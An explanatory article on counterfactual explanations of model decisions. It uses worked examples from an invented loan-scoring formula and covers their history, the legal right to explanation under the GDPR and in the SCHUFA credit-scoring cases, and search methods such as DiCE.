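# Counterfactual Explanations of AI Decisions: What-If Queries and What They Hold Fixed

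## What is a counterfactual explanation of a model's decision?

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to an AI model would have had to differ for the model to give a specified different output. One example is "With savings of $10,000, you would have received the loan." Researchers have mostly studied these explanations for automated decisions about individual people, in lending, university admissions or medical risk scoring. Such a model may be too complicated to describe to the person being assessed, but anyone with access to it can still change the input and see the result.

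Take an invented lender whose model scores each applicant as

income + 2 × savings − debt,

with every amount in thousands of dollars, and approves at 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, savings of 4 and debt of 10. Her score is 40 + 8 − 10 = 38, so the lender refuses her. She is 12 points short. An income of 52 would have closed the gap, and so would savings of 10, because each thousand saved counts double.

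| | Income | Savings | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual application | 40 | 4 | 10 | 38 | refusal |
| Higher income | 52 | 4 | 10 | 50 | approval |
| Higher savings | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 | approval |
| Some of both | 46 | 7 | 10 | 50 | approval |
| No debt | 40 | 4 | 0 | 48 | refusal |

The input here is the list of three numbers, and the output is the score and the resulting decision. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's decision changes. For this lender, it is every combination that scores exactly 50, and these combinations form a plane in the three-dimensional space of possible applications. The philosopher Freiesleben (2020) uses this geometric view to define three terms in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. An "alternative" is any input whose output differs from the original's,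 a "counterfactual" is the closest alternative, and a counterfactual explanation presents the counterfactual in a form a person can understand.

Validity means that the model gives the changed input the other decision. Clearing the applicant's debt fails this test because her score would be 48, which doesn't change the decision. The property is weaker than its name suggests, since it concerns only her application. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish weak validity, where putting the new values into this one input changes the decision, from strong validity, where every input containing those values gets a different decision. Savings of 10 are weakly valid for the applicant but not strongly valid, because someone with the same savings, an income of 20 and a debt of 10 scores only 30. No amount of savings would be strongly valid at this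 lender, because a large enough debt would cancel it out. Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can both guarantee strong validity and always return an explanation made up entirely of new values.

Minimality means that the changed input differs from the original no more than necessary, by a stated measure of distance. One reason to require it is that an unnecessary change looks like a cause. Savings of 10 and an income of 45 would also have brought approval, but the extra income is not needed. Freiesleben gives a worse example, in which the suggested change includes the applicant's gender although gender made no difference to the prediction.

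The phrase "by a stated measure" matters because different measures make different changes the smallest. Counted in thousands of dollars, the savings change (6) is half the size of the income change (12). In percentages, the income change is smaller, at 30% compared with 150% for savings. By straight-line distance, the smallest change is to raise income by 2, raise savings by 4 and reduce debt by 2, a distance of about 4.9. The lender's formula doesn't determine which of these three answers is minimal. The combined change is shorter than either single change, but the applicant has to take in three changes at once. Evaluators therefore often count the number of altered variables separately. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for these methods, has one measure for distance and another for this "sparsity".

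Plausibility means that the changed input could describe a real case. If only debt changed, it would have to fall to −2 for approval. The formula accepts −2, and the change is no larger in dollars than the raise, but no applicant owes a negative amount. Most failures are less obvious and involve combinations of values that rarely occur together, so *CEL* scores plausibility by how probable the changed input is under a statistical model of the data. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) distinguish plausible from feasible in *Algorithmic Recourse*: plausible means believable, and feasible means possible to do. An applicant ten years younger is plausible, but the change isn't feasible because the real applicant can't become younger.

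### Where the idea came from

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced counterfactual explanations to explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is denied a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations that would help people understand, contest or change a decision without having to know how the model works internally.

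Part of their argument comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that a different fact explains a belief if the person would not hold the belief were that fact false. In the lender example, the belief is that the applicant should not get a loan, and the other fact might be that she has savings of only 4. A fact can explain a belief even if the belief is wrong. In a footnote, they describe someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn, where the star sign explains the trust but has nothing to do with trustworthiness.

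The idea of a smallest change also comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who judged a what-if statement by the closest possible world in which its "if" part is true. Psychology gave reason to expect that people would want such answers. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) cites Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, which concluded that people who ask "why P?" typically mean "why P rather than Q?", with the Q left unspoken. The refused applicant wants to know why she was refused rather than approved. Ruth Byrne's findings, which Freiesleben summarises, also support this. She found that the what-ifs people make up for themselves tend to lead to better outcomes and to change things that were recent and under someone's control.

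Counterfactual explanations also had forerunners within AI. Wachter and colleagues note that the explanations given by earlier rule-based expert systems convert easily into counterfactuals. For example, if a system recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit, its explanation supports the statement that it would not have recommended one had inflation been lower. David Martens and Foster Provost came closer by looking for the words to delete from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult". Deleting words does not work for quantities like income, which the 2017 proposal also covered. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2020), by Verma, Dickerson and Hines, reviewed 39 papers with algorithms for generating such explanations.

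### Two forms of the question

A what-if query comes in two forms. The forward form specifies a change and asks for the output, such as what the model would have decided with an income of 45. A counterfactual explanation answers the reverse form, which specifies an output, such as an approval, and asks what would have had to differ to get it. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), which draws on interviews with 20 designers of AI products about what users want to know, labels the forward form "What if" and the reverse form "How to be that".

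Answering the forward form takes one run of the model. With inputs of 45, 4 and 10, the model returns 43, a refusal. This requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a program built at Google on that basis. A user edits the values of a case, re-runs the model and sees the new result. The program also shows the closest counterfactual to the case and highlights the differences, so it handles both forms of the query.

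The reverse form is harder because a model only runs from inputs to outputs. The lender's formula is simple enough to solve backwards with school algebra. A neural network usually can't be solved this way, so someone has to search through possible inputs, either by running the model on candidates or by using its slope to choose the next one. The number of possible inputs grows quickly with the number of questions on a form, and thirty yes/no questions already allow more than a billion different applications.

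Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard this search is for models with yes/no inputs. They asked whether flipping at most *k* inputs can change the decision. For decision trees, and for linear formulas with a threshold like the lender's, an algorithm can answer this in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set of flips is quick (count them, run the network once), but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find such a set, or rule one out, quickly in every case.

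This worst-case result concerns the guaranteed minimum and doesn't rule out finding counterfactual explanations for neural networks. Wachter and colleagues found them for small networks with the same kind of optimiser that trains a network, starting from several random points and keeping the best result. Such a search can't guarantee that no smaller change exists, but one forward run is enough to confirm that the counterfactual is valid.

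The forward form is also incomplete. "If her income had been 45" gives only one of the model's three inputs. The calculation above held the other two, savings and debt, fixed at the applicant's actual figures of 4 and 10, though this wasn't part of the question. Wachter and colleagues include this convention in their definition, with the condition that "all other variables had remained constant", but people usually leave it out in everyday speech.

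### A claim about the model and a claim about the world

If the convention isn't stated, "had your income been 52, you would have been approved" can mean two things. It can be a claim about the model, that it approves an application with income 52, savings 4 and debt 10. We can check this by arithmetic. It can also be a claim about the world, that the lender would have approved this woman if she had earned 52. This depends on what the rest of her application would then have looked like. Suppose the better-paid job was in a more expensive city and she would have borrowed another 5 to move there. Her score would have been 52 + 8 − 15 = 45, and the lender would have refused her. The lender's formula contains no information about how people come to have their income, savings and debt, so running the model more times can't test the claim about the world.

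Holding other features fixed can also overstate the change a person needs to make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. With the balance held fixed, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two changes together reach the threshold. Someone who took the $100,000 figure as advice would aim for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

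In their survey, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish the question "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" from "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" Answering the first requires knowing only how the model's inputs relate to its prediction. Answering the second also requires knowing the causal relations among the inputs, which data alone generally cannot establish. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still divides the subject into explaining an outcome and recommending actions.

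A counterfactual explanation can also fail as a plan because circumstances change over time. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who is told that a higher salary and one fewer loan would have been enough. She spends five years meeting those conditions, then is refused again because she is now too old or because the bank has switched to another algorithm. The explanation is still true of the original model. But a plan based on it assumes that the model will be the same when the applicant returns, an assumption that Verma and colleagues identify and that fails if the bank changes algorithms.

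People hear more in a counterfactual explanation than a claim about the model. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a loan applicant reads the explanation as a guide to behaviour that would bring approval, and may assume it stays valid even if some of her other details change. That reading can be wrong for a complex model, and it can be wrong for the simple lender too. Savings of 10 put the applicant exactly on the decision boundary, so if her debt has meanwhile risen from 10 to 11, she falls below it with a score of 49.

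A model's prediction is also distinct from the outcome it predicts. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) points out that a prediction is always an effect of the model's inputs, whereas the real outcome may be a cause of them. For example, a model might diagnose an infection from a patient's temperature. A lower temperature would have changed the diagnosis, and a pill that reduces the fever may well change it, but the patient would still have the infection.

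Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats variables as independent, and they defended the choice because accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to a lay audience. They also argued that independence is a sensible assumption when checking data for mistakes. If a clerk typed 40 as an applicant's income but her payslip shows 52, correcting the entry leaves her savings and debt unchanged, so the claim about the model and the claim about the world agree. If she really earned 40, however, earning 52 might also have changed her savings and debt, and whether the lender would have approved her depends on those.

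## Why answer with a what-if instead of disclosing how the model works?

The lender in the example could publish its formula. The applicant would see that she is 12 points short and that each thousand saved counts double. She could also answer any forward what-if query herself, including one about a debt that has grown since she applied. With a formula this short, she would learn more from disclosure than from any single counterfactual explanation. The case for what-ifs applies when a model is too large to read or its owner doesn't want to publish it.

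Wachter and colleagues saw two obstacles to disclosing how a model works. The internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interconnected variables, and they thought it extremely hard to explain this to a layperson well enough for her to reason about the model's behaviour. Owners also have reasons to resist, because disclosure may give away trade secrets, expose other people's data or help applicants game the system. A counterfactual explanation describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model, such as income, so owners can give one without revealing how the model works.

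The secrecy is only partial, though. If the lender says that an income of 52 or savings of 10 would have been enough, the applicant can work out that 12,000 of income counts as much as 6,000 of savings. If the lender adds that an income of 46 and a debt of 4 would also have been enough, and she knows that the formula is linear, these three points determine the decision boundary. She could then predict every decision the lender makes. A few answers reveal far less about a neural network, because its boundary has no such short description.

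### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it and get a better one from the current model. A single counterfactual explanation may serve some of these aims better than others.

An applicant who wants to understand the decision learns from "savings of 10 would have been enough" that savings counted and that she missed approval by 6,000, but not that income counted too. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that several varied counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one.

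A counterfactual helps people contest a decision mainly by showing which mistakes matter. Suppose the applicant finds that the lender recorded a debt of 10 when she owes 8, and overlooked a second account holding 6,000. Correcting the debt raises her score to only 40, while correcting the savings raises it to 50, so the savings error is the one to dispute.

Changing a future decision is the hardest aim to achieve, because it depends on the claim about the world being true and on the lender keeping its model.

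Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to be "unconditional", meaning that people would receive them after approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a human had taken part in the decision. An approved applicant might find one useful because, if she had scored exactly 50, she would learn that she would have been refused the loan with another thousand of debt.

Developers also use what-if queries to look for faults, even though they already have the model. A developer can change an input that should make no difference, such as gender, run the model again and see whether the decision changes, then repeat this for every application on file and count the reversals. The reverse query, which searches for input changes that would produce a different result, can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. When Wachter and colleagues computed counterfactuals for a model that predicted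 law students' grades, one counterfactual changed the student's race along with the test score, which showed that the model was using race.

A what-if query that finds no discrimination is weaker evidence than one that does. If a model relies on postcode, and postcode is closely related to ethnic origin, changing the recorded ethnic origin but not the postcode may leave the decision the same. The model could still treat ethnic groups very differently.

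### Why this rather than that?

Tim Miller's review found that people's why-questions are usually contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. He calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". A complete account of why the lender refused the applicant would include every weight in the formula, the threshold, her whole financial history and the lender's decision to use a model. But she only wants to know why she was refused rather than approved, so the answer can leave out everything that would have been the same either way.

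The foil can be something other than an approval of the same application. The applicant may be comparing herself with a neighbour who got a loan with an income of 45, savings of 8 and a debt of 8. The neighbour scored 53, which is 15 points more than she did, with 5 of those points coming from income, 8 from savings and 2 from debt. Or she may be thinking of last year, when the same lender approved her with an income of 52 and the same savings and debt. In that case the answer is that her income fell by 12. The reply "because your savings were only 4" fits the question about an approval, but it answers neither of these questions.

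Miller's account supports contrastive answers in general. A counterfactual explanation is one kind, and it fits when the person wants to know what would have made the same model produce a different output. Miller's evidence concerns explanations between people, so user studies are needed to test whether such answers help people deal with a model.

### Comparison with feature attribution

Feature attribution is the main alternative for explaining a single decision. It gives each input a share of the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a reference case. For a linear formula, the share is the input's weight times its difference from the reference value. SHAP is a widely used attribution method based on a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players. It gives the same shares for a linear formula when the inputs are independent.

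Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 55, savings of 8 and a debt of 12.

| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Attribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| Savings | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| Debt | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Score | 38 | 59 | −21 |

The attributions add up to the 21-point difference between the two scores. They cover every input, whereas "savings of 10" leaves out income and debt. With attributions, the lender also doesn't have to choose among many possible counterfactuals.

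But the attributions explain the score and not the decision, because the approval threshold of 50 isn't used to calculate them. If the lender lowered the threshold to 35, the applicant would get her loan and the attributions would still be −15, −8 and +2. They also don't show how much she would need to change. Income has the largest negative share, yet she could reach 50 by saving 6,000 more, which is half the amount she would need in extra income. Debt has a positive share because she owes less than average, but each thousand she repaid would still add a point.

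The attributions also depend on the reference case. Suppose applicants who only just get a loan have, on average, an income of 42, savings of 10 and a debt of 12, for a score of 50. Measured against this average, the refused applicant's attributions are −2 for income, −12 for savings and +2 for debt. Low income was the main reason for her score in the first comparison, but low savings is the main reason in this one. Both are correct, since the first explains why she scored lower than most applicants and the second explains why she scored lower than people who barely passed.

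This matters in practice in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, which lenders give in an adverse-action notice. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, describes ways of selecting the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Another uses the average of all applicants. These are the two comparisons just made, so a notice could put savings first under one method and income first under the other. The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the commentary accepts "length of residence" as a reason, without any statement that the residence was too short. US law therefore requires reasons but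 not counterfactuals, so a lender can comply without telling the applicant that another 6,000 in savings would have been enough.

### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

European law comes closer to what-ifs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that this was not a legally binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, and they proposed counterfactuals as explanations companies could provide voluntarily. The Court of Justice ruled otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025, recognising "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced.

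The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

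The Viennese court appointed an expert to say what information the agency had to give CK. The expert's list amounted to disclosing how the model worked. It included the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

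The Court of Justice took a different view of what makes information meaningful. In paragraph 59, it held that merely communicating a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, would not be enough, since neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The right exists to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do unless they understand the reasons for it. The agency still had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, however complex the operations were. If the Viennese court found that the score the agency gave CK differed from the result that led to the refusal, CK had what Miller calls a foil, and the agency also had to explain the difference.

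In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice wrote that for profiling like this, the Viennese court "could" accept a what-if explanation, which would tell CK how far a "variation" in her data would have changed the result. The Court permitted this kind of explanation but did not require it. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment refers only to explaining the procedure and principles.

The Court of Justice also didn't specify what the what-if holds fixed. Unlike the definition by Wachter and colleagues, paragraph 62 doesn't require everything else to stay constant, or state whether the data should vary one at a time or together. The lender could tell the applicant what the decision would have been with an income of 52, savings of 4 and a debt of 10, or what it would have been with that income if her debt had also risen to 15 when she moved to a better-paid job. Both describe a variation in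 her data, but they lead to opposite decisions.

The Court of Justice rejected the agency's position that trade secrecy excused it from giving CK anything more. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. An Austrian provision that generally ruled out access where it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

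### One German court's version of the what-if

Two months later, a regional court in Bavaria issued an order based on paragraph 62. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the claimant had applied to a series of banks for consumer loans of around €3,000, and all of them had refused. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, had sent the banks scores for her. The court ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score and to state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. It also awarded her €3,000 because she felt powerless, not knowing which of her data counted for or against her or how she should behave.

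The court preferred this to a formula because it would help the claimant avoid conduct that lowered her score, whereas she could do nothing with an algorithm. The court also thought this information would not allow competitors to rebuild SCHUFA's system. SCHUFA had announced that it would give comparable information in future cases.

When an item is a record, such as a report of an unpaid bill, leaving it out clearly means deleting it and scoring the rest of the file. Leaving out a quantity that everyone has is ambiguous. The invented lender could treat the missing figure as zero or use the average applicant's figure instead.

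| Input left out | Score with zero in its place | Score with the average in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | 53 |
| Savings | 30 | 46 |
| Debt | 48 | 36 |

Leaving out the debt raises the applicant's score from 38 to 48 under the first convention and lowers it to 36 under the second. She would learn that her debt counted either against her or in her favour, depending on a choice the order doesn't mention.

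The court did anticipate another difficulty, that items can affect a score together but not individually. Suppose a lender deducts 12 points from anyone with at least one missed payment, and an applicant has missed two. Deleting either record changes nothing, because the other still triggers the deduction. An item-by-item list would suggest that missed payments played no part. The order therefore requires SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and to state what the score would be without the group.

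Even a perfect list of this kind is not a counterfactual explanation of the refusal, because SCHUFA calculates the score but each bank decides what score it will accept. If one company had calculated the applicant's score of 38 and another had set the threshold of 50, the first could tell her that savings of 10 would have raised her score to 50, but only the second could tell her that 50 was enough.

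### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four similar cases on 21 October 2026, and SCHUFA won all four appeals. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court set aside the parts of the Dresden higher regional court's rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing. Much in the court's reasons nevertheless favours the claimants.

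Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the case of a man who had received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of all the scores it had sent out about him in the previous twelve months. For enquiries by the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference. The letter used plus and minus signs to rate each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history.

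SCHUFA's appeal succeeded mainly because the Dresden court had not asked whether the scores had harmed the man. The right to an explanation applies only if a third party relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with him. This may exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for consumers' own information and never sends to companies. The federal judges also found two of his requests too vague, one for the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and one for the score's "Aussagekraft", roughly its informative value.

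If the Dresden court does find that a score led to a refusal, however, the letter was not enough. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind its ratings, how it weighs the types of data against one another, and obvious puzzles such as the widely differing scores. It would not owe the man a complex formula. But it could not refuse just by claiming that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, because even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected, and a court or authority must weigh the interests involved.

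The federal judges also required less proof of the harm than six higher regional courts had. As Pfitzer explains, three parties are involved and none has all the information. A claimant therefore needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an unfavourable decision followed around the same time. The courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that.

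The explanation these judgments describe is closer to feature attribution than to a counterfactual. The man would learn from the criteria and weights what lowered his score, but not necessarily what change would have led the bank to accept him.

Austria's supreme administrative court also requires an actual decision, not just the possibility of harm. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit rating a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a poor rating could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments, but it had not established that the company refused him anything. This leaves out people who want to know where they stand before they apply. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warned that the German judgments set a dangerous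 course, even though SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

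Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the high-risk rules for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay would cover the rules that classify a system as high-risk but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Because the right in Article 86 depends on that classification, a refused applicant could probably not make much use of it before December 2027 under the proposed timetable.

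### Does a what-if justify the decision?

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have satisfied the lender's rule, but not whether the rule is a good one. "With savings of 10, you would have received the loan" doesn't explain why savings should count double or why the threshold should be 50. If she thinks the lender treated her unfairly, she may feel that the explanation doesn't address her complaint.

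Sometimes a what-if is enough to show that a rule is bad. If a lender truthfully told an applicant, "had you been born under another star sign, you would have received the loan", nobody would need further evidence that something was wrong. The same is true of an answer that changes only the applicant's race. Wachter and colleagues therefore had good reason to make contesting decisions one of their aims.

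This works only if the explanation mentions the improper ground. Suppose the lender also adds 12 points for applicants from the richer side of town. The refused applicant lives on the other side, so her score is still 38. "With savings of 10, you would have been approved" is valid, and so is "with an address on the richer side of town, you would have been approved." The lender can give her only the first answer, which is true and would help her reapply but wouldn't show her what she might want to contest. To support a challenge, an explanation would at least have to report the changes that the lender would prefer not to mention.

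Disclosing the formula would expose the bonus for an address, which is an advantage over a selected counterfactual. But it wouldn't settle whether the bonus was justified. That depends on facts such as whether people on the richer side repay more reliably, and on whether the law allows a lender to use an address even if they do.

The Bayreuth case contains an argument of this sort. The claimant objected to SCHUFA's use of address data. The court saw nothing unlawful in using the number of her previous addresses, because SCHUFA had said, and nobody had disputed, that people who move often also often miss payments or are hard for creditors to reach. A what-if could have told her how much her moves had lowered her score, but it could not have supplied or tested that statistical claim.

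The right to an explanation does not extend that far in Germany either. The Federal Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not entitle a person to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. LG Bayreuth had earlier dismissed a similar request, remarking that a probability value is a probability value. The objection is correct about counterfactual explanations, but it applies equally to the weights and criteria that these courts require to be disclosed. Checking whether a scoring rule is justified requires comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did, and a refused applicant does not have those records.

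## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

Finding a counterfactual for a neural network takes a search, and the search needs a rule for ranking candidates. Wachter and colleagues proposed choosing the changed input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term penalizes missing that output, d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how heavily a miss counts relative to that distance. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts x′, whereas training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data.

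To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then add up the results. The median absolute deviation measures how much the feature typically varies between people. Suppose five applicants have incomes of 35, 45, 55, 60 and 80. The median is 55, the incomes differ from it by 20, 10, 0, 5 and 25, and the median of those differences is 10. If the top earner made 800 instead of 80, the median absolute deviation would still be 10, but the standard deviation would rise from about 15 to about 300.

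### Running the search

If the lender's target is a score of 50 and distance is the total change in thousands, the best candidate depends on λ.

| λ | Savings in the best candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 8.75 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 9.875 | 49.75 |
| 10 | 9.9875 | 49.975 |

When λ is tiny, the penalty for missing the target score of 50 is so small that the best candidate is the original application. As λ grows, the candidate's score approaches 50 but never reaches it, because the penalty for a very small miss is smaller than the added distance from the original application needed to correct it. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve for x′, raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to 50. With a strict threshold, the tolerance must be chosen carefully, because this lender would still refuse an application that scores 49.975.

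For a neural network, the software calculates how a small change in each input would affect the sum, adjusts the inputs to lower it, and repeats. A run can stop at a candidate with a lower sum than its neighbours even though a better one exists further away, so Wachter and colleagues started runs from several random points. Candidates other than the best one can serve as alternative explanations.

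This method needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. A set of decision trees has no useful slope, because its output stays flat and then jumps. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that people commonly use evolutionary methods for such models. These methods randomly alter a pool of candidates and keep the better ones.

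Another approach is to find any input that gets the other decision and then shrink the change. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes a tool, CFNOW, that works this way. At the invented lender, the search could start from the neighbour who got a loan with an income of 45, savings of 8, a debt of 8 and a score of 53. Putting the debt back to the applicant's 10 lowers the score to 51, and reducing the income to 44 lowers it to exactly 50. The search stops there because undoing any more of the income or savings change would lead to a refusal. The answer is valid, but it changes 8,000 in total when a 6,000 change in savings would have been enough.

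### Three distances, three explanations

Suppose the median absolute deviations among the lender's applicants are 10 for income, 3 for savings and 5 for debt. The table gives the size of three valid changes under three measures of distance, with the smallest in bold.

| Distance | Income +12 | Savings +6 | Income +2, savings +4, debt −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 12 | **6** | 8 |
| Total change, scaled by deviation | **1.2** | 2.0 | 1.9 |
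| Straight-line distance | 12 | 6 | **4.9** |

Whoever chooses the distance measure therefore decides whether the explanation is more savings, more income, or an income of 42 with savings of 8 and a debt of 8.

Measuring distance as total change favours changing a single feature, because the tenth thousand adds as much distance as the first. The closest counterfactual changes only the feature that adds the most points per unit of distance. Without scaling, that is savings, at 2 points per thousand. After scaling, one unit of distance is 10,000 of income, 3,000 of savings or 5,000 of debt, worth 10, 6 and 5 points, so the feature to change is income. Straight-line distance squares each change before adding them up, so a large change in one feature adds disproportionately to the distance, and the closest counterfactual spreads the change across features.

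Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in their model of law students' grades. They asked what changes would have given each student an average predicted grade. One student had a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a huge change in grade average counted as a small distance. Scaling by standard deviation gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The measure based on median absolute deviation left the grade average at 2.7 and raised only the exam score, to 34.9.

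The network also took race as a number, 0 or 1, and the search at first produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

Scaling makes the units comparable, but it doesn't measure how hard a change is. Incomes vary widely because people have different jobs, but that doesn't mean this applicant could easily earn another 12,000. The method also fails if more than half of applicants share a value, such as having no debt, because the deviation is then zero. Wachter and colleagues offered their measure only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task.

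### What later methods add

Verma and colleagues describe much of the later work as additions to the same sum. Researchers restricted the search to features a person can change and added penalties for changing many features and for leaving the region where real data lie. Some also trained a second model to produce counterfactuals directly, which avoids a new search for every person.

The original sum allows a search to make the applicant younger. To rule out such changes, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave each feature a list of values that the person could move to. Age has no such values, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards can't fall from 5 to 0.5. They then wrote the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. Each permitted value has a variable that is 1 if the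 value is chosen and 0 if not. The solver chooses at most one new value per feature and looks for the combination that brings approval with the lowest penalty for change.

Such limits can change the answer. If the applicant's income could rise only in steps of 5, reaching a score of 50 through income alone would take a raise of 15, a scaled distance of 1.5. An income of 50 with savings of 5 also scores 50, at a distance of about 1.3.

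In the experiments by Ustun and colleagues, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the easiest action or a proof that no permitted action would work. The proof is useful because when other methods find no answer, one may still exist. For example, if the applicant can't raise her income or her savings, repaying her whole debt brings her only to 48, so she has no way to get the loan under this model. Ustun and colleagues proposed adding a list of workable changes, which they call a flipset, to the adverse-action notices that US lenders send. Their method works only for linear models and models that can be rewritten as linear.

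A single counterfactual explanation is no help if it depends on something the person can't change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for a set of counterfactuals and rewards variety among them. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and never more than 1. Moving them further apart therefore soon adds too little reward to justify the extra distance from the original. For larger sets, DiCE uses the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities, which is also 0 when two counterfactuals are identical.

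DiCE also changes the penalty for missing the target. When a model outputs a probability of approval, the squared penalty keeps pushing the candidate towards 1, which can lead to needlessly large changes because anything above 0.5 would be enough. Mothilal and colleagues use a penalty that drops to zero at a probability of about 0.73, safely past the threshold. A final step restores features with small changes to their original values for as long as the decision holds.

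In tests on 500 cases from datasets on income, loans, credit risk and bail, almost all of DiCE's answers were valid and distinct, even when ten were requested per person. Methods without the diversity reward returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. On the bail data, which had only one numerical feature, most of the ten answers from the next best method were unusable. However, DiCE's answers lay further from the original case. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* still used DiCE as a standard baseline in 2026.

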